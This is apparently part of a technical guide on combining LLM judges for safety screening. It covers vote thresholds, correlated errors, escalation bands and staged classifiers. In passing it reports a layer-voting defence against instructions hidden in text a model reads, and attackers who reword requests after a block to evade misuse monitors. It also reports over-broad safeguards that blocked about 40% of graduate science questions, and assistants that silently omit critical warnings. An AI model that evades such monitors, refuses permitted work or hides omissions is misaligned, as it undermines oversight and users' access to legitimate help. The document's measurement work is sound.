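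CARE usually assumes that the strongest shared factor in the judges' scores is quality, which fails if the judges' strongest shared tendency is a bias. Shin and Sala, who also worked on CARE, prove in *VoirDire* (2026) that in a simple model, judges' scores alone cannot show which shared factor is quality and which is bias, no matter how many scores are collected. In their tests, both versions of CARE were less accurate than a majority vote on two of six classification and preference tasks.

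Their alternative is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as formatting or length, and see which judges' scores change. The method then gives less weight to the score patterns that respond to such changes. It was the most accurate method on five of the six tasks, with toxic comments the exception. A team using a panel to label requests could make some requests blunter or politer without changing what the user is asking for. If several judges change their labels together, their agreement on blunt requests deserves less weight. This method can only find biases that someone has thought to test for.

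The main results in these three papers leave out the best single judge, so they don't show whether any of these methods would beat it.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable outputs

Missing votes can cause ties even on a panel with an odd number of judges, as they did in Young and Moody's study. With three labels, ties can also occur when every judge votes. Kohli's nine judges tied on 1.1% of MNLI items, and a fixed pseudo-random rule broke the ties. Such a rule is fair for measuring average accuracy but would be a poor way to decide whether to answer someone's request. A weighted vote rarely ties, but a probability close to 0.5 is hardly more informative than a tie.

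If the labels are ordered, the panel can also use the median vote. Suppose two judges call a request harmless, one calls it dual-use and two call it harmful. Harmless and harmful tie, but the median vote is dual-use, and three of the five judges agree that the request is not harmless. The request can therefore go through the dual-use procedure, even though only one judge chose that label.

A refusal needs its own code in the data, separate from a garbled answer. Software that searches a judge's reply for the word "harmful" will find it in "I can't help with harmful content" and wrongly record the refusal as a "harmful" vote. Kohli replaced unreadable answers with random labels. These made up less than 0.1% of all labels, so they had little effect, but the same method would add many meaningless votes on a panel with frequent failures.

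The simplest way to handle a missing vote in a weighted vote is to leave it out of the multiplication. This is correct only if the judge is equally likely to fail on sensitive and harmless requests. If the judge refuses to label 10% of the sensitive requests in a labelled sample and 0.5% of the harmless ones, a refusal multiplies the odds that the request is sensitive by 20. The team would have to measure those rates again whenever the model or its host's filter changed.

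### When to keep the individual votes

A live service needs one decision per request, but it should still store every judge's vote because vote totals lose information when judges differ in quality. In the first example, with one flag from three judges and 10% prevalence, the probability was 0.43 when the strong judge cast the flag and would have been 0.007 if a weak judge had cast it.

Publishing individual votes with a data set also lets later users drop a judge or apply new weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a majority of three judges to decide whether models had refused requests, then had another model check a sample of the labels. Most of that model's disagreements with the majority were in cases where the three judges had split. This pattern doesn't show which labels were wrong, but finding it required a record of the individual votes.

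Scores can hold more information than votes. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) kept the probability that each judge assigned to every possible score and trained a small model to weight the judges differently for each example. The combined scores beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 test settings. The best way to combine scores depended on the task and the judges, which is another reason to store the original outputs.

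A single label is misleading for some requests, even if the service needs one. When judges split because a policy is unclear or because they weigh the risks differently, a 3–2 vote can produce a "harmful" label that looks as certain as one from a unanimous vote. A benchmark can report such requests separately, and a classifier can learn from the vote shares instead of yes-or-no labels.

### Separate votes or discussion

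Judges can also discuss a case before deciding. *DialogGuard* (2025), which evaluates responses to sensitive conversations, does this in two ways. In one, a second model corrects the first model's judgment. In the other, one model argues that a response is risky, another argues that it is not, and a third scores the debate after each round. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a similar debate between a critic and a defender, but identifies clear refusals first and limits the number of rounds.

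Discussion can help when one judge notices something the others missed, such as that a harmless-sounding chemical is an ingredient of a weapon, because judges who vote separately can't share what they notice. But judges can also adopt one another's mistakes. Hu and Qu found that messages from fictitious peers changed most of their judges' correct labels. *Estimating System Accuracy Using Fallible Expert Ratings* similarly warns that human raters who work together will not necessarily converge on the right answer.

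The two debate designs assign opposite sides, which should reduce the pressure to conform because each side has to keep arguing its case. But one model still gives the final score, so a debate is closer to a better-prepared single judge than to a panel.

Discussion also invalidates the probabilities from a weighted vote, because the judges' error rates were measured for separate votes. Suppose the two weak judges persuade the strong one to pass the request in the first example. If a team treated the three passes as independent votes, the calculated probability at 10% prevalence would fall from 0.43 to 0.0008, even if the weak judges had offered no new facts. The team would instead need to measure how often the discussion as a whole reaches the wrong label.

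Separate votes are the better starting point for most panels because they cost less to run and make shared errors easier to measure. A team that wants to try discussion can limit it to requests on which the first votes split, then use human-labelled requests to check whether discussion corrects more labels than it changes from right to wrong.

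## Setting thresholds for flagging, passing and escalating

Teams that use a panel have to make two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the judges' labels for a whole set of requests are reliable enough to use, which teams usually test by requiring a minimum agreement coefficient, such as a kappa of 0.8. The second is how to handle a single request, such as one that three of five judges have flagged. This second decision requires a vote threshold, which can't be derived from kappa.

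### Same kappa, different thresholds

Suppose two panels of five judges, whose errors are independent, label a trial set in which half the requests are sensitive. Each judge on the eager panel has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, while each judge on the cautious panel has rates of 0.70 and 0.05. On either panel, any two judges have a kappa of 0.45.

| Votes needed to flag | Eager panel: misses | Eager panel: false alarms | Cautious panel: misses | Cautious panel: false alarms |
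|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003% | 47.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 47.2% | 0.003% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a simple majority is a poor threshold for both panels. The eager panel should require four votes to flag a request, and the cautious panel two. Kappa is the same for both because it measures how much the judges disagree, not the direction of their errors.

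Kappa is also a poor guide to how well voting will work. If two judges each detect 90% of sensitive requests, wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones and make independent errors, their kappa at 1% prevalence is only 0.13, so a minimum of 0.8 would rule them out. Yet a majority vote of five such judges detects 99.1% of sensitive requests and wrongly flags 0.12% of harmless ones. Five judges that made identical errors would have a kappa of 1, but no vote threshold would make them better than one judge. To set a threshold, a team needs to know the judges' error rates, how much their errors overlap, the prevalence of sensitive requests and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

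### From one vote to five

The table below shows every possible threshold for five independent judges with those rates (0.90 and 0.05). The last two columns are the expected errors in 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are sensitive.

| Votes needed to flag | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitive requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 0.01 | 22,396 |
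| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 0.5 | 2,237 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 9 | 115 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 81 | 3 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% | 410 | 0.03 |

Requiring all five votes lowers the detection rate far below that of a single judge, because each judge has a separate 10% chance of blocking the flag. If only one vote is required, the panel flags more than a fifth of all harmless requests.

Requiring three votes instead of two looks worthwhile, since it removes about 2,100 false alarms and adds 8 misses. Requiring four instead of three removes another 112 false alarms and adds 73 misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

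### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is sensitive, given its votes. Passing it costs p times the cost of a miss, on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a sensitive request is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the cut-off for flagging is a 50% probability that the request is sensitive. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

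At 1% prevalence, the probability that a request is sensitive is 0.4% if exactly two of the five judges vote to flag it, 39% if exactly three do, and 99% if exactly four do. The threshold for flagging is therefore three votes if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and four if they are equally bad.

A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is enough to set the threshold. Changing one judge's vote from pass to flag multiplies the odds that the request is sensitive by 171, so the probabilities for neighbouring vote counts are far apart. A threshold of three is best whenever a miss is between about 1.5 and 262 times as bad as a false alarm, so a team that can't decide between 10 and 50 would use three either way.

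Prevalence has a similar effect. At 10% prevalence, three votes imply an 88% probability that the request is sensitive, which justifies a flag even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. At 0.05%, the share of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimated contain signs of suicidal thinking, three votes imply only a 3% probability. The panel would need four votes even if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold chosen on a trial set with a high share of sensitive requests will therefore usually be too low for live traffic.

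The harm an error causes also depends on the kind of request. Wrongly refusing a question about medication does more harm than wrongly refusing a request for a rude joke, and missing a request for help with a pathogen does more harm than either. One panel can use several thresholds, provided that the team knows which category each request belongs to. The same rule works for weighted votes, which produce a probability directly.

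### When the judges' errors overlap

The figures so far assume that judges make errors independently, which real judges rarely do. The next table keeps the error rates and 1% prevalence but adds an error correlation of 0.4 for both misses and false alarms, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured. It uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which some requests are harder than others for every judge.

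| Judges that flagged the request | Probability it is sensitive, independent errors | Probability it is sensitive, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 99% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 54% |

When the judges' errors overlap, a request that all five flag is only slightly more likely than not to be sensitive. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging should be four votes, compared with three when errors are independent. If the two are equally bad, it should be all five. A majority vote would find 92.5% of sensitive requests and wrongly flag 3.6% of harmless ones, about 30 times the false-alarm rate with independent errors.

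Correlated errors among the judges do so much harm because harmless requests are common. If judges err independently, four of them almost never flag the same harmless request, so four votes are strong evidence that a request is sensitive. But once some harmless requests mislead most of the judges, those requests can outnumber the sensitive ones at every vote count below five.

Some published guarantees depend on errors not overlapping. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a defence against instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Several layers of the model vote on whether the text is suspicious. Assuming that non-adjacent layers are approximately independent, the paper derives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. If each layer is wrong on 10% of harmless inputs and half the votes are enough to raise an alarm, the limit for 20 layers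 is 0.17%. If the layers' errors had a correlation of 0.4, the false-alarm rate under the model used in the table would stay above 6% however many layers voted. The limit may hold for that system, but a team would have to measure the overlap in errors to know.

### Measuring the probability for each vote count

A team can avoid making assumptions about how much the judges' errors overlap by having people label a sample of requests at each vote count. The share labeled sensitive at each count is the probability to use in the cost rule, and it already includes the effect of shared errors.

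Kohli published this kind of breakdown for nine judges on the MNLI language-inference set. The table leaves out the 11% of items with less common vote patterns, such as a split among all three labels.

| Vote split | Items | Majority label correct | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
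| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Kohli found that the majority was wrong on more than a third of items with a 7–2 split, too many to treat that margin as safe. If the judges' errors were independent, such a majority would almost certainly be right. The 7–2 majorities were no more reliable than the 6–3 majorities, although each group had fewer than 150 items, so the study could have missed a small difference.

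The invented sample of 1,600 human-labelled requests from the section on checking panels can be used the same way. People labelled 6.5% of requests with one or two votes as sensitive, 43.5% of those with three or four, and 83.5% of those with all five. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the panel should flag only requests with all five votes. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 4.8%, so the panel should flag even requests with one or two votes.

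That second conclusion is uncertain because the 6.5% comes from 13 sensitive requests in a sample of 200, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 11%. The sample also combines requests that got one vote with requests that got two, and the two groups probably have different rates of sensitive requests. Further human labels would be most useful for estimating those rates separately, since more labels for the unanimous group wouldn't change any decision.

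### A middle band for escalation

Sending a request to a person adds a third option. If the reviewer always gets the answer right, escalation costs only the review itself. It is the cheapest option when:

cost of review / cost of a miss < p < 1 − cost of review / cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss 20 and a review 0.2. The panel then passes requests with a probability below 1%, flags those above 80% and escalates those in the band between. If a review cost more than about 0.95 units, the band would disappear and the ordinary cost rule would apply.

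If the judges' errors are independent and prevalence is 1%, only requests with exactly three votes fall in the review band, about 185 in 100,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, all requests with two or more votes fall in it, about 7,400 in 100,000, and none is certain enough to flag automatically. An estimate of the review workload that ignores this correlation can therefore be too low by a factor of 40.

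In the human-labelled sample, the escalation band covers the 3,200 requests with one to four votes to flag. The panel flags the 1,800 that every judge flagged and passes the 95,000 that none did. An estimated 95 of the passed requests are sensitive, and no escalation band based on votes can catch them.

If there are too few reviewers for the whole band, the team can rank requests by how much a review would reduce the expected loss, which is the expected loss from the better automatic decision minus the loss from reviewing. With the losses assumed here, requests with about a 5% probability of being sensitive come first, because passing and flagging them both carry a high expected loss. Requests with a 3–2 split don't necessarily come first, because a close vote isn't the same as an even chance that the request is sensitive.

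Escalating to a stronger model costs less than escalating to a person, but the model can repeat the panel's errors. Its error rate needs to be measured on the requests the panel actually escalates, because these are harder than average. The expected cost of its errors is then included in the cost of review.

### Trust or Escalate

A threshold tuned on one sample may do worse on new data. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee. The task was to predict which of two summaries or chatbot answers people would prefer, and a judge could decline to choose when its confidence was low. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the comparisons the judge decides, and an allowed chance of missing it, such as 10%.

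The method needs a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that people have already labelled. It starts with a very strict confidence cut-off, counts the judge's errors among the comparisons that meet it, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. If the limit is within the target, the method relaxes the cut-off slightly and tests again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut-off that passed.

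Because of the confidence limit, a judge's accuracy on the calibration items must exceed the target for it to pass. For a 90% target, a judge that accepts 100 calibration items can make at most five errors, and a judge with no errors needs at least 22 accepted items. Kohli's 319 unanimous items included 29 errors, so 90.9% were correct, which would pass for an 88% target but not for a 90% one.

Jung and colleagues also arranged judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judged each comparison first. If its confidence fell below a cut-off, the comparison went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. Each judge had its own cut-off, calibrated on the items that the earlier judges had escalated. The table shows results on a set of summaries with a 90% target, over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

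| Method | Comparisons decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its stated probability is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, lowest cut-off with under 10% errors in the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the confidence limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method in the third row is close to what many teams would do, and it failed more than half the time. A cut-off that only just meets the target on one sample will often miss it on another. The method in the second row failed because the models were overconfident. To get better confidence scores, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge several times with examples of different annotators' choices and averaged the probabilities.

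A panel could use its vote count as the confidence score. Errors shared by the judges would make the panel decline more requests, but the guarantee would still hold because the calibration set would reveal those errors. A five-judge panel has only three levels of agreement (3–2, 4–1 and 5–0), so the cut-off can't be finely adjusted.

The guarantee mainly assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration set and that errors become rarer as confidence rises. Jung and colleagues tested the first assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. That was a fairly mild change, though, since the task and the kind of users stayed the same. A safety panel may face people who deliberately change how they phrase requests.

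The second assumption becomes less reliable with more options. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. They compared pairs of confidence cut-offs and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people, which would happen about half the time if confidence were unrelated to agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on the summaries, this share rose from 14% with 5 options to 34% with 20. They propose making a shortlist first, then either choosing from it or declining to choose. A panel that only flags or passes requests shouldn't have this problem, but one that assigns them to 20 categories of harm might.

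The bigger difficulty with rare requests is that the guarantee covers agreement with people, not the share of sensitive requests missed. If 1% of requests are sensitive, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99% of the time and meets a 95% target without finding any of them. A safety team should instead set a limit on the share of sensitive requests that the system passes without review. To show with 90% confidence that this share is below 5%, the team needs at least 45 human-labelled sensitive requests, none of which the system passed without review. At 1% prevalence, a calibration set of 500 requests, the size Jung and colleagues used for the summaries, would contain only about five sensitive ones.

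Several later methods offer similar guarantees but differ in what they limit and how they handle uncertainty. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among the comparisons that the judge accepts. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), an unsure judge returns both answers and defers to a person, which never counts as an error. If half the items are deferred, a 5% limit across all items therefore allows a 10% error rate among the rest. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge first searches the web. Items that remain uncertain are marked for human review, but the study excluded them and did not carry out the review.

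When Jung and colleagues collected extra human labels, an average of 81.5% of people chose the majority answer on comparisons the judges had declined, compared with 90.2% on those they had accepted. The judges were declining the right items, but a single human reviewer is also less reliable on them. The escalation formula above assumes a perfect reviewer, so it makes the band somewhat too wide.

### The effect of requiring unanimity

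Some researchers count a finding only if all the judges agree on it. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested whether AI assistants leave out important warnings when their stored notes mention that a user prefers short answers. Two judges checked each answer for the critical points and for any disclosure to the user that something was missing. They agreed on disclosure 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25, so Cahyono counted an omission as silent only if neither judge saw a disclosure.

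If both judges reported disclosures about equally often, these figures imply that both saw one in about 5% of answers and only one did in another 19%. About 25% of answers therefore count as disclosing an omission under Cahyono's rule, but only about 5% would if both judges had to see the disclosure.

The rule suits the study's main claim because it makes silent omissions harder to find. Even so, 97% to 100% of the omissions in the three most affected models were silent after a web page had planted a preference for short answers without warnings. The rule is lenient for another of the study's claims. Cahyono found that a one-line instruction to mention any gaps cut silent omissions by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 54% of answers to 5%, while the share missing a critical point fell only from 68% to 58%. Since one judge's report of a disclosure is enough, some of the drop in silent omissions could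 come from a judge that reports disclosures too readily. Publishing the results under both rules would show how much, and so would human labels, which the study lacks.

The main result of Brackin's study of contradictions in privacy policies depends heavily on its use of a majority vote. In the newer set of policies, a majority of three judges confirmed 32 contradictions (33 before a correction) at 15 companies. Requiring unanimity would have left 12 at 8 companies and lowered the share of companies with a contradiction from 12.2% to 6.5%, just below the 95% interval of 7.0% to 19.3% for the majority result. Because such intervals account only for the choice of companies, they don't show how much the result depends on the voting rule.

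Requiring unanimity would mostly have given the strictest judge a veto. The Google model labeled 6.5% of the pairs contradictory, compared with 13.0% for the Anthropic model and 16.4% for the OpenAI model. Of the 33 original findings, 16 had passed even though the Google model disagreed. No privacy expert checked the labels, so it is unknown whether the Google model was right about those 16.

An earlier pilot suggests that the panel was already too strict. Using a previous version of the method, one reviewer examined 71 pairs that a screening model had marked as contradictory and judged 45 to be genuine contradictions. The panel rejected 57 of the 71, so it must have rejected at least 31 of those 45. One reviewer's opinion is limited evidence, but if it is roughly right, the larger problem was that the panel rejected genuine contradictions, and requiring unanimity would have made this worse.

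In a later run with different judges, the share of companies with a contradiction was almost the same, at 13.0%, but only 9 of the original 15 companies appeared again. The judges were not the only cause, because the run also used new models to extract statements from the policies and a filter excluded some of the original pairs. The overall percentage seems fairly stable, but decisions about particular companies are much less so, and the two need separate tests.

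Requiring unanimity doesn't always make an overall result more stable. *Safety Direction Adapter* used three judges to measure whether a patch made models safer. Relying on one judge instead of the majority could erase or reverse the measured gain for some models, and keeping only unanimous cases did not make the overall results consistent. Repeating the analysis at each possible threshold takes little work and shows readers whether a conclusion depends on the threshold.

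### Fixed rules such as "kappa above 0.8"

A fixed minimum kappa is simple and prevents a team from lowering its standard after seeing the results, but the same number can be too strict for one set of prompts and meaningless for another. In their earlier study, Young and Moody reported a kappa of 1.000 for MalwareBench, where all five judges labelled all 320 prompts CODE. (Strictly, kappa is undefined in that case.) For RMCBench, where nearly every label was also CODE, kappa was about 0. MalwareBench would meet a minimum of 0.8 and RMCBench would not, although the judges behaved almost identically on both. CySecBench, at 0.775, would also fall short, although its borderline prompts make it the best test of the instruction.

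The coefficient is also a poor guide to accuracy. Kohli's panel had an alpha of 0.55 on MNLI, 0.55 on SNLI and 0.58 on AlphaNLI, all below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. Its accuracy on the three sets was 72%, 78% and 89%. The verbal grades for kappa have the same weakness, since they are only names for ranges of kappa values.

A minimum kappa is more useful if the team calculates it from the error rates it needs. Suppose each judge must have a detection rate of at least 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05. In a trial set where half the requests are sensitive, two such judges with independent errors would have a kappa of at least 0.72, and shared errors would only raise it. A kappa well below 0.72 therefore suggests that at least one judge falls short. In a set where 10% of requests are sensitive, the minimum is 0.56.

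A panel that meets the minimum kappa still needs to be checked against reference labels, because shared mistakes can also produce a high kappa. A kappa below the minimum is a good reason to stop and find the cause before paying for those labels. The team should compare the minimum with the lower end of kappa's confidence interval, since a small trial can pass by luck.

How much a low agreement coefficient matters also depends on the use. Disputed items are a defect in a benchmark that will publish every label, and the team can remove or mark them. For a system that screens live requests, the whole system's detection and false-alarm rates matter more. A panel with modest agreement can be good enough if its measured error rates are acceptable and reviewers can handle the requests it escalates.

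### When to rewrite the policy instead

Changing the vote threshold helps when judges apply the same rule with different degrees of caution, but if they apply different rules, it only changes which rule determines the result. Under Brackin's instruction, statements about different products do not contradict each other. The panel still confirmed contradictions in several pairs where a company made a promise about one product or group of users and described a general practice elsewhere. It was unclear from the policies whether the general practice covered that product or group. Requiring three votes instead of two might have removed some of these pairs, but it would not have settled how to treat them.

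The wording of a label can cause the same problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues told their judges to call a query benign if its intent was "definitely benign" and malicious if it was "definitely malicious". Dual-use covered queries whose intent was unclear and which "could be used in malicious ways". The dual-use label therefore combines doubt about the user with the potential for misuse. If a student is clearly asking an honest question about toxins, but the answer could help a poisoner, a judge could reasonably choose either benign or dual-use. This may partly explain why the judges called such different shares of the advice queries benign. Asking separately about intent and about what the answer makes possible would be more likely to help than a new cut-off.

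Definitions and cut-offs can also differ between tests that seem to measure the same thing. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. HEx-PHI rates how unsafe responses are from 1 to 5, and the study treats 4 or above as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions checks whether the model answered the question. Lowering the HEx-PHI cut-off to 3 would label more responses unsafe, but the two scorers would still measure different things. The study runs every scorer on every benchmark's prompts, which separates the scorer's effect from the prompts' effect.

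A team can usually tell which problem it has by reading about 50 requests with split votes. If the policy gives a clear answer for most of them, the judges are making mistakes, and a different threshold or a better judge may help. If the readers can't agree on the answer either, or the splits cluster around one kind of request, the policy needs another rule. The team then has to rerun the judges with the new rule and remeasure the probability for each vote count, because the same count may now correspond to a different probability.

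## Running and maintaining a live screen

A screen for live traffic has to label requests within seconds, and both the requests and the judges keep changing after launch. Few services can afford to run five large models on every request, so a panel usually runs offline or only on requests that a cheaper classifier passes to it.

### Precision when sensitive requests are rare

Suppose a classifier is tested on a balanced set, in which half the requests are sensitive, and flags 95% of the sensitive requests and 5% of the rest. If both rates stay the same on live traffic, a million requests produce the following flags.

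| Prevalence | Sensitive requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

As prevalence falls below 1%, false alarms hardly increase because nearly all requests are already harmless, while correct flags fall in proportion to prevalence. At 0.1%, reviewers would read about 54 flagged requests for each sensitive one they find.

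A stricter cut-off raises precision. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%, the classifier would flag 700 sensitive and 999 harmless requests at 0.1% prevalence, for a precision of 41%. However, it would miss 300 of the 1,000 sensitive requests instead of 50. Accuracy on the balanced set would fall from 95% to 85%, so the stricter cut-off would look like a mistake there. With a second stage to remove most of the false alarms, the first classifier can stay lenient.

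### Screening in stages

In the invented example below, a lightweight classifier with the original 95% and 5% rates labels a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are sensitive. A stronger model rechecks everything the classifier flags, and a panel votes on the requests that the stronger model labels with low confidence.

| Stage | Requests received | Sensitive among them | Sent to the next stage | Finally flagged |
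|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,900 | 0 |
| Stronger model | 50,900 | 950 | 3,000 | 980 (780 sensitive) |
| Panel of five | 3,000 | 150 | 0 | 405 (120 sensitive) |

The system flags 1,385 requests, 900 of them sensitive, for a detection rate of 90% and a precision of 65%. If the cheap classifier costs a hundredth as much per request as a large model, screening the whole day's requests costs as much as 75,900 large-model calls. Running the panel on every request would take five million calls. Two-thirds of the system's cost comes from the stronger model, and nearly all of that model's calls are for the cheap classifier's false alarms.

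The team has to test the stronger model on requests that the classifier has flagged, because the two will share some errors. Suppose the stronger model would wrongly flag 1% of all harmless requests. If its errors were independent of the classifier's, it would flag about 500 of the 49,950 harmless requests it receives. With an error correlation of 0.21, it would flag about 5,000. If it also found 95% of the sensitive requests it received, its precision would fall from 64% to 15%.

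Only 0.3% of users in this example wait for the panel, but they must wait until its slowest judge answers. If each judge answers within two seconds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five do so only 77% of the time. With a threshold of three votes, the service can stop as soon as three judges agree. It can also call three judges first and the other two only if those three split, which always gives the same label as calling all five. About 85% of the requests in Young and Moody's malicious-code study would have needed only three judges. The saving would be smaller on requests that were difficult for an earlier stage.

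A panel can also check what the cheap classifier passes. The 50 sensitive requests it misses are among 949,100 passed ones, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 41% chance of including any. If a panel labels 100,000 of the passed requests overnight, people need to read only those it flags. At the majority-vote error rates calculated earlier, the flagged requests would include about 120 harmless ones if the judges' errors are independent, and about 3,600 if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. Any misses that people confirm are good training examples for the cheap classifier, particularly if its original training set left out disputed requests.

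Large services also run several screens at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers that each look for one kind of harm during the conversation. Their false alarms can accumulate, so ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests could together flag as many as 1%. A flag need not end in a refusal. If a user seems to be producing spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt, and it stops the response entirely only in a narrow set of cases. A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a milder intervention, which justifies a lower threshold.

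### Self-assessment as a single-judge alternative

A separate judge has to read the whole conversation again, which takes a lot of compute when conversations are long. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this. After each response, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

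The assessment adds little computation because the model's intermediate results from reading the conversation are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the increase at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model rather than detection and false-alarm rates against human labels. If the stronger classifier flagged 5,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would match 3,900 of those flags and add about 9,950 of its own. Some of the extra flags would be false alarms, and others would be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier had missed. Zhang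 and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so at least some of its extra flags were right.

Shared errors could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview as the teacher when training the self-assessments. Training rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to the teacher's. If the teacher misjudged some kind of request, the self-assessments would probably repeat the mistake, and a comparison with a related model might not reveal it. Human labels on a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations would reveal such mistakes.

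In a test of four model sizes, the share of violations the method caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% with the smallest model to 96% with the largest. The method also worked on some kinds of harm that were missing from its training. After Anthropic removed the examples of financial fraud, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks as they happened, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who sees a block can change the wording and try again. Anthropic therefore runs the method in the background and groups the flags by organisation every night. Accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team. In one investigation, this process found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

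Grouping flags by organisation also reduces false alarms. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an organisation with 100 conversations a day would get five or more flags on only about 0.3% of days. But false flags aren't independent at a security firm whose ordinary work resembles hacking. The firm would get them every day, for the same reason that judges share errors. An organisation with 10,000 conversations would average 100 false flags, so its flag rate is more informative than its total.

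### Choosing and reporting a launch cut-off

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, accepting many false alarms because it considered a miss far worse. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. After launch, the company rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail, with feedback from experts, to allow more harmless uses.

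Those false alarms were especially common on scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when blocked answers counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked roughly 40% of the questions. An average false-alarm rate over all traffic would have hidden this, because few users ask such questions.

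Falling back to another model made some false alarms less harmful, because a user who gets an answer from a weaker model is usually better off than one who gets a refusal. On the Agents' Last Exam test, the safeguards routed some tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on those tasks and 22.8% on the ones Fable 5 completed itself, though the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

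OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Although this is a single image classifier rather than a judge panel, choosing its cut-off involves the same problems. The card reports offline tests separately from an online evaluation and includes a section on interpreting precision in the online results.

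OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The comparison is useful for choosing between two classifiers because it reflects the real mix of uploads, but it doesn't show how many abusive images both missed.

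The results from OpenAI's early partners measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a strict cut-off. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that also depends on the company's ban policy. SafetyKit found a 90% detection rate for one category, sexualised drawings or animations of children. None of these figures predicts precision on another platform, where abusive images may be more or less common.

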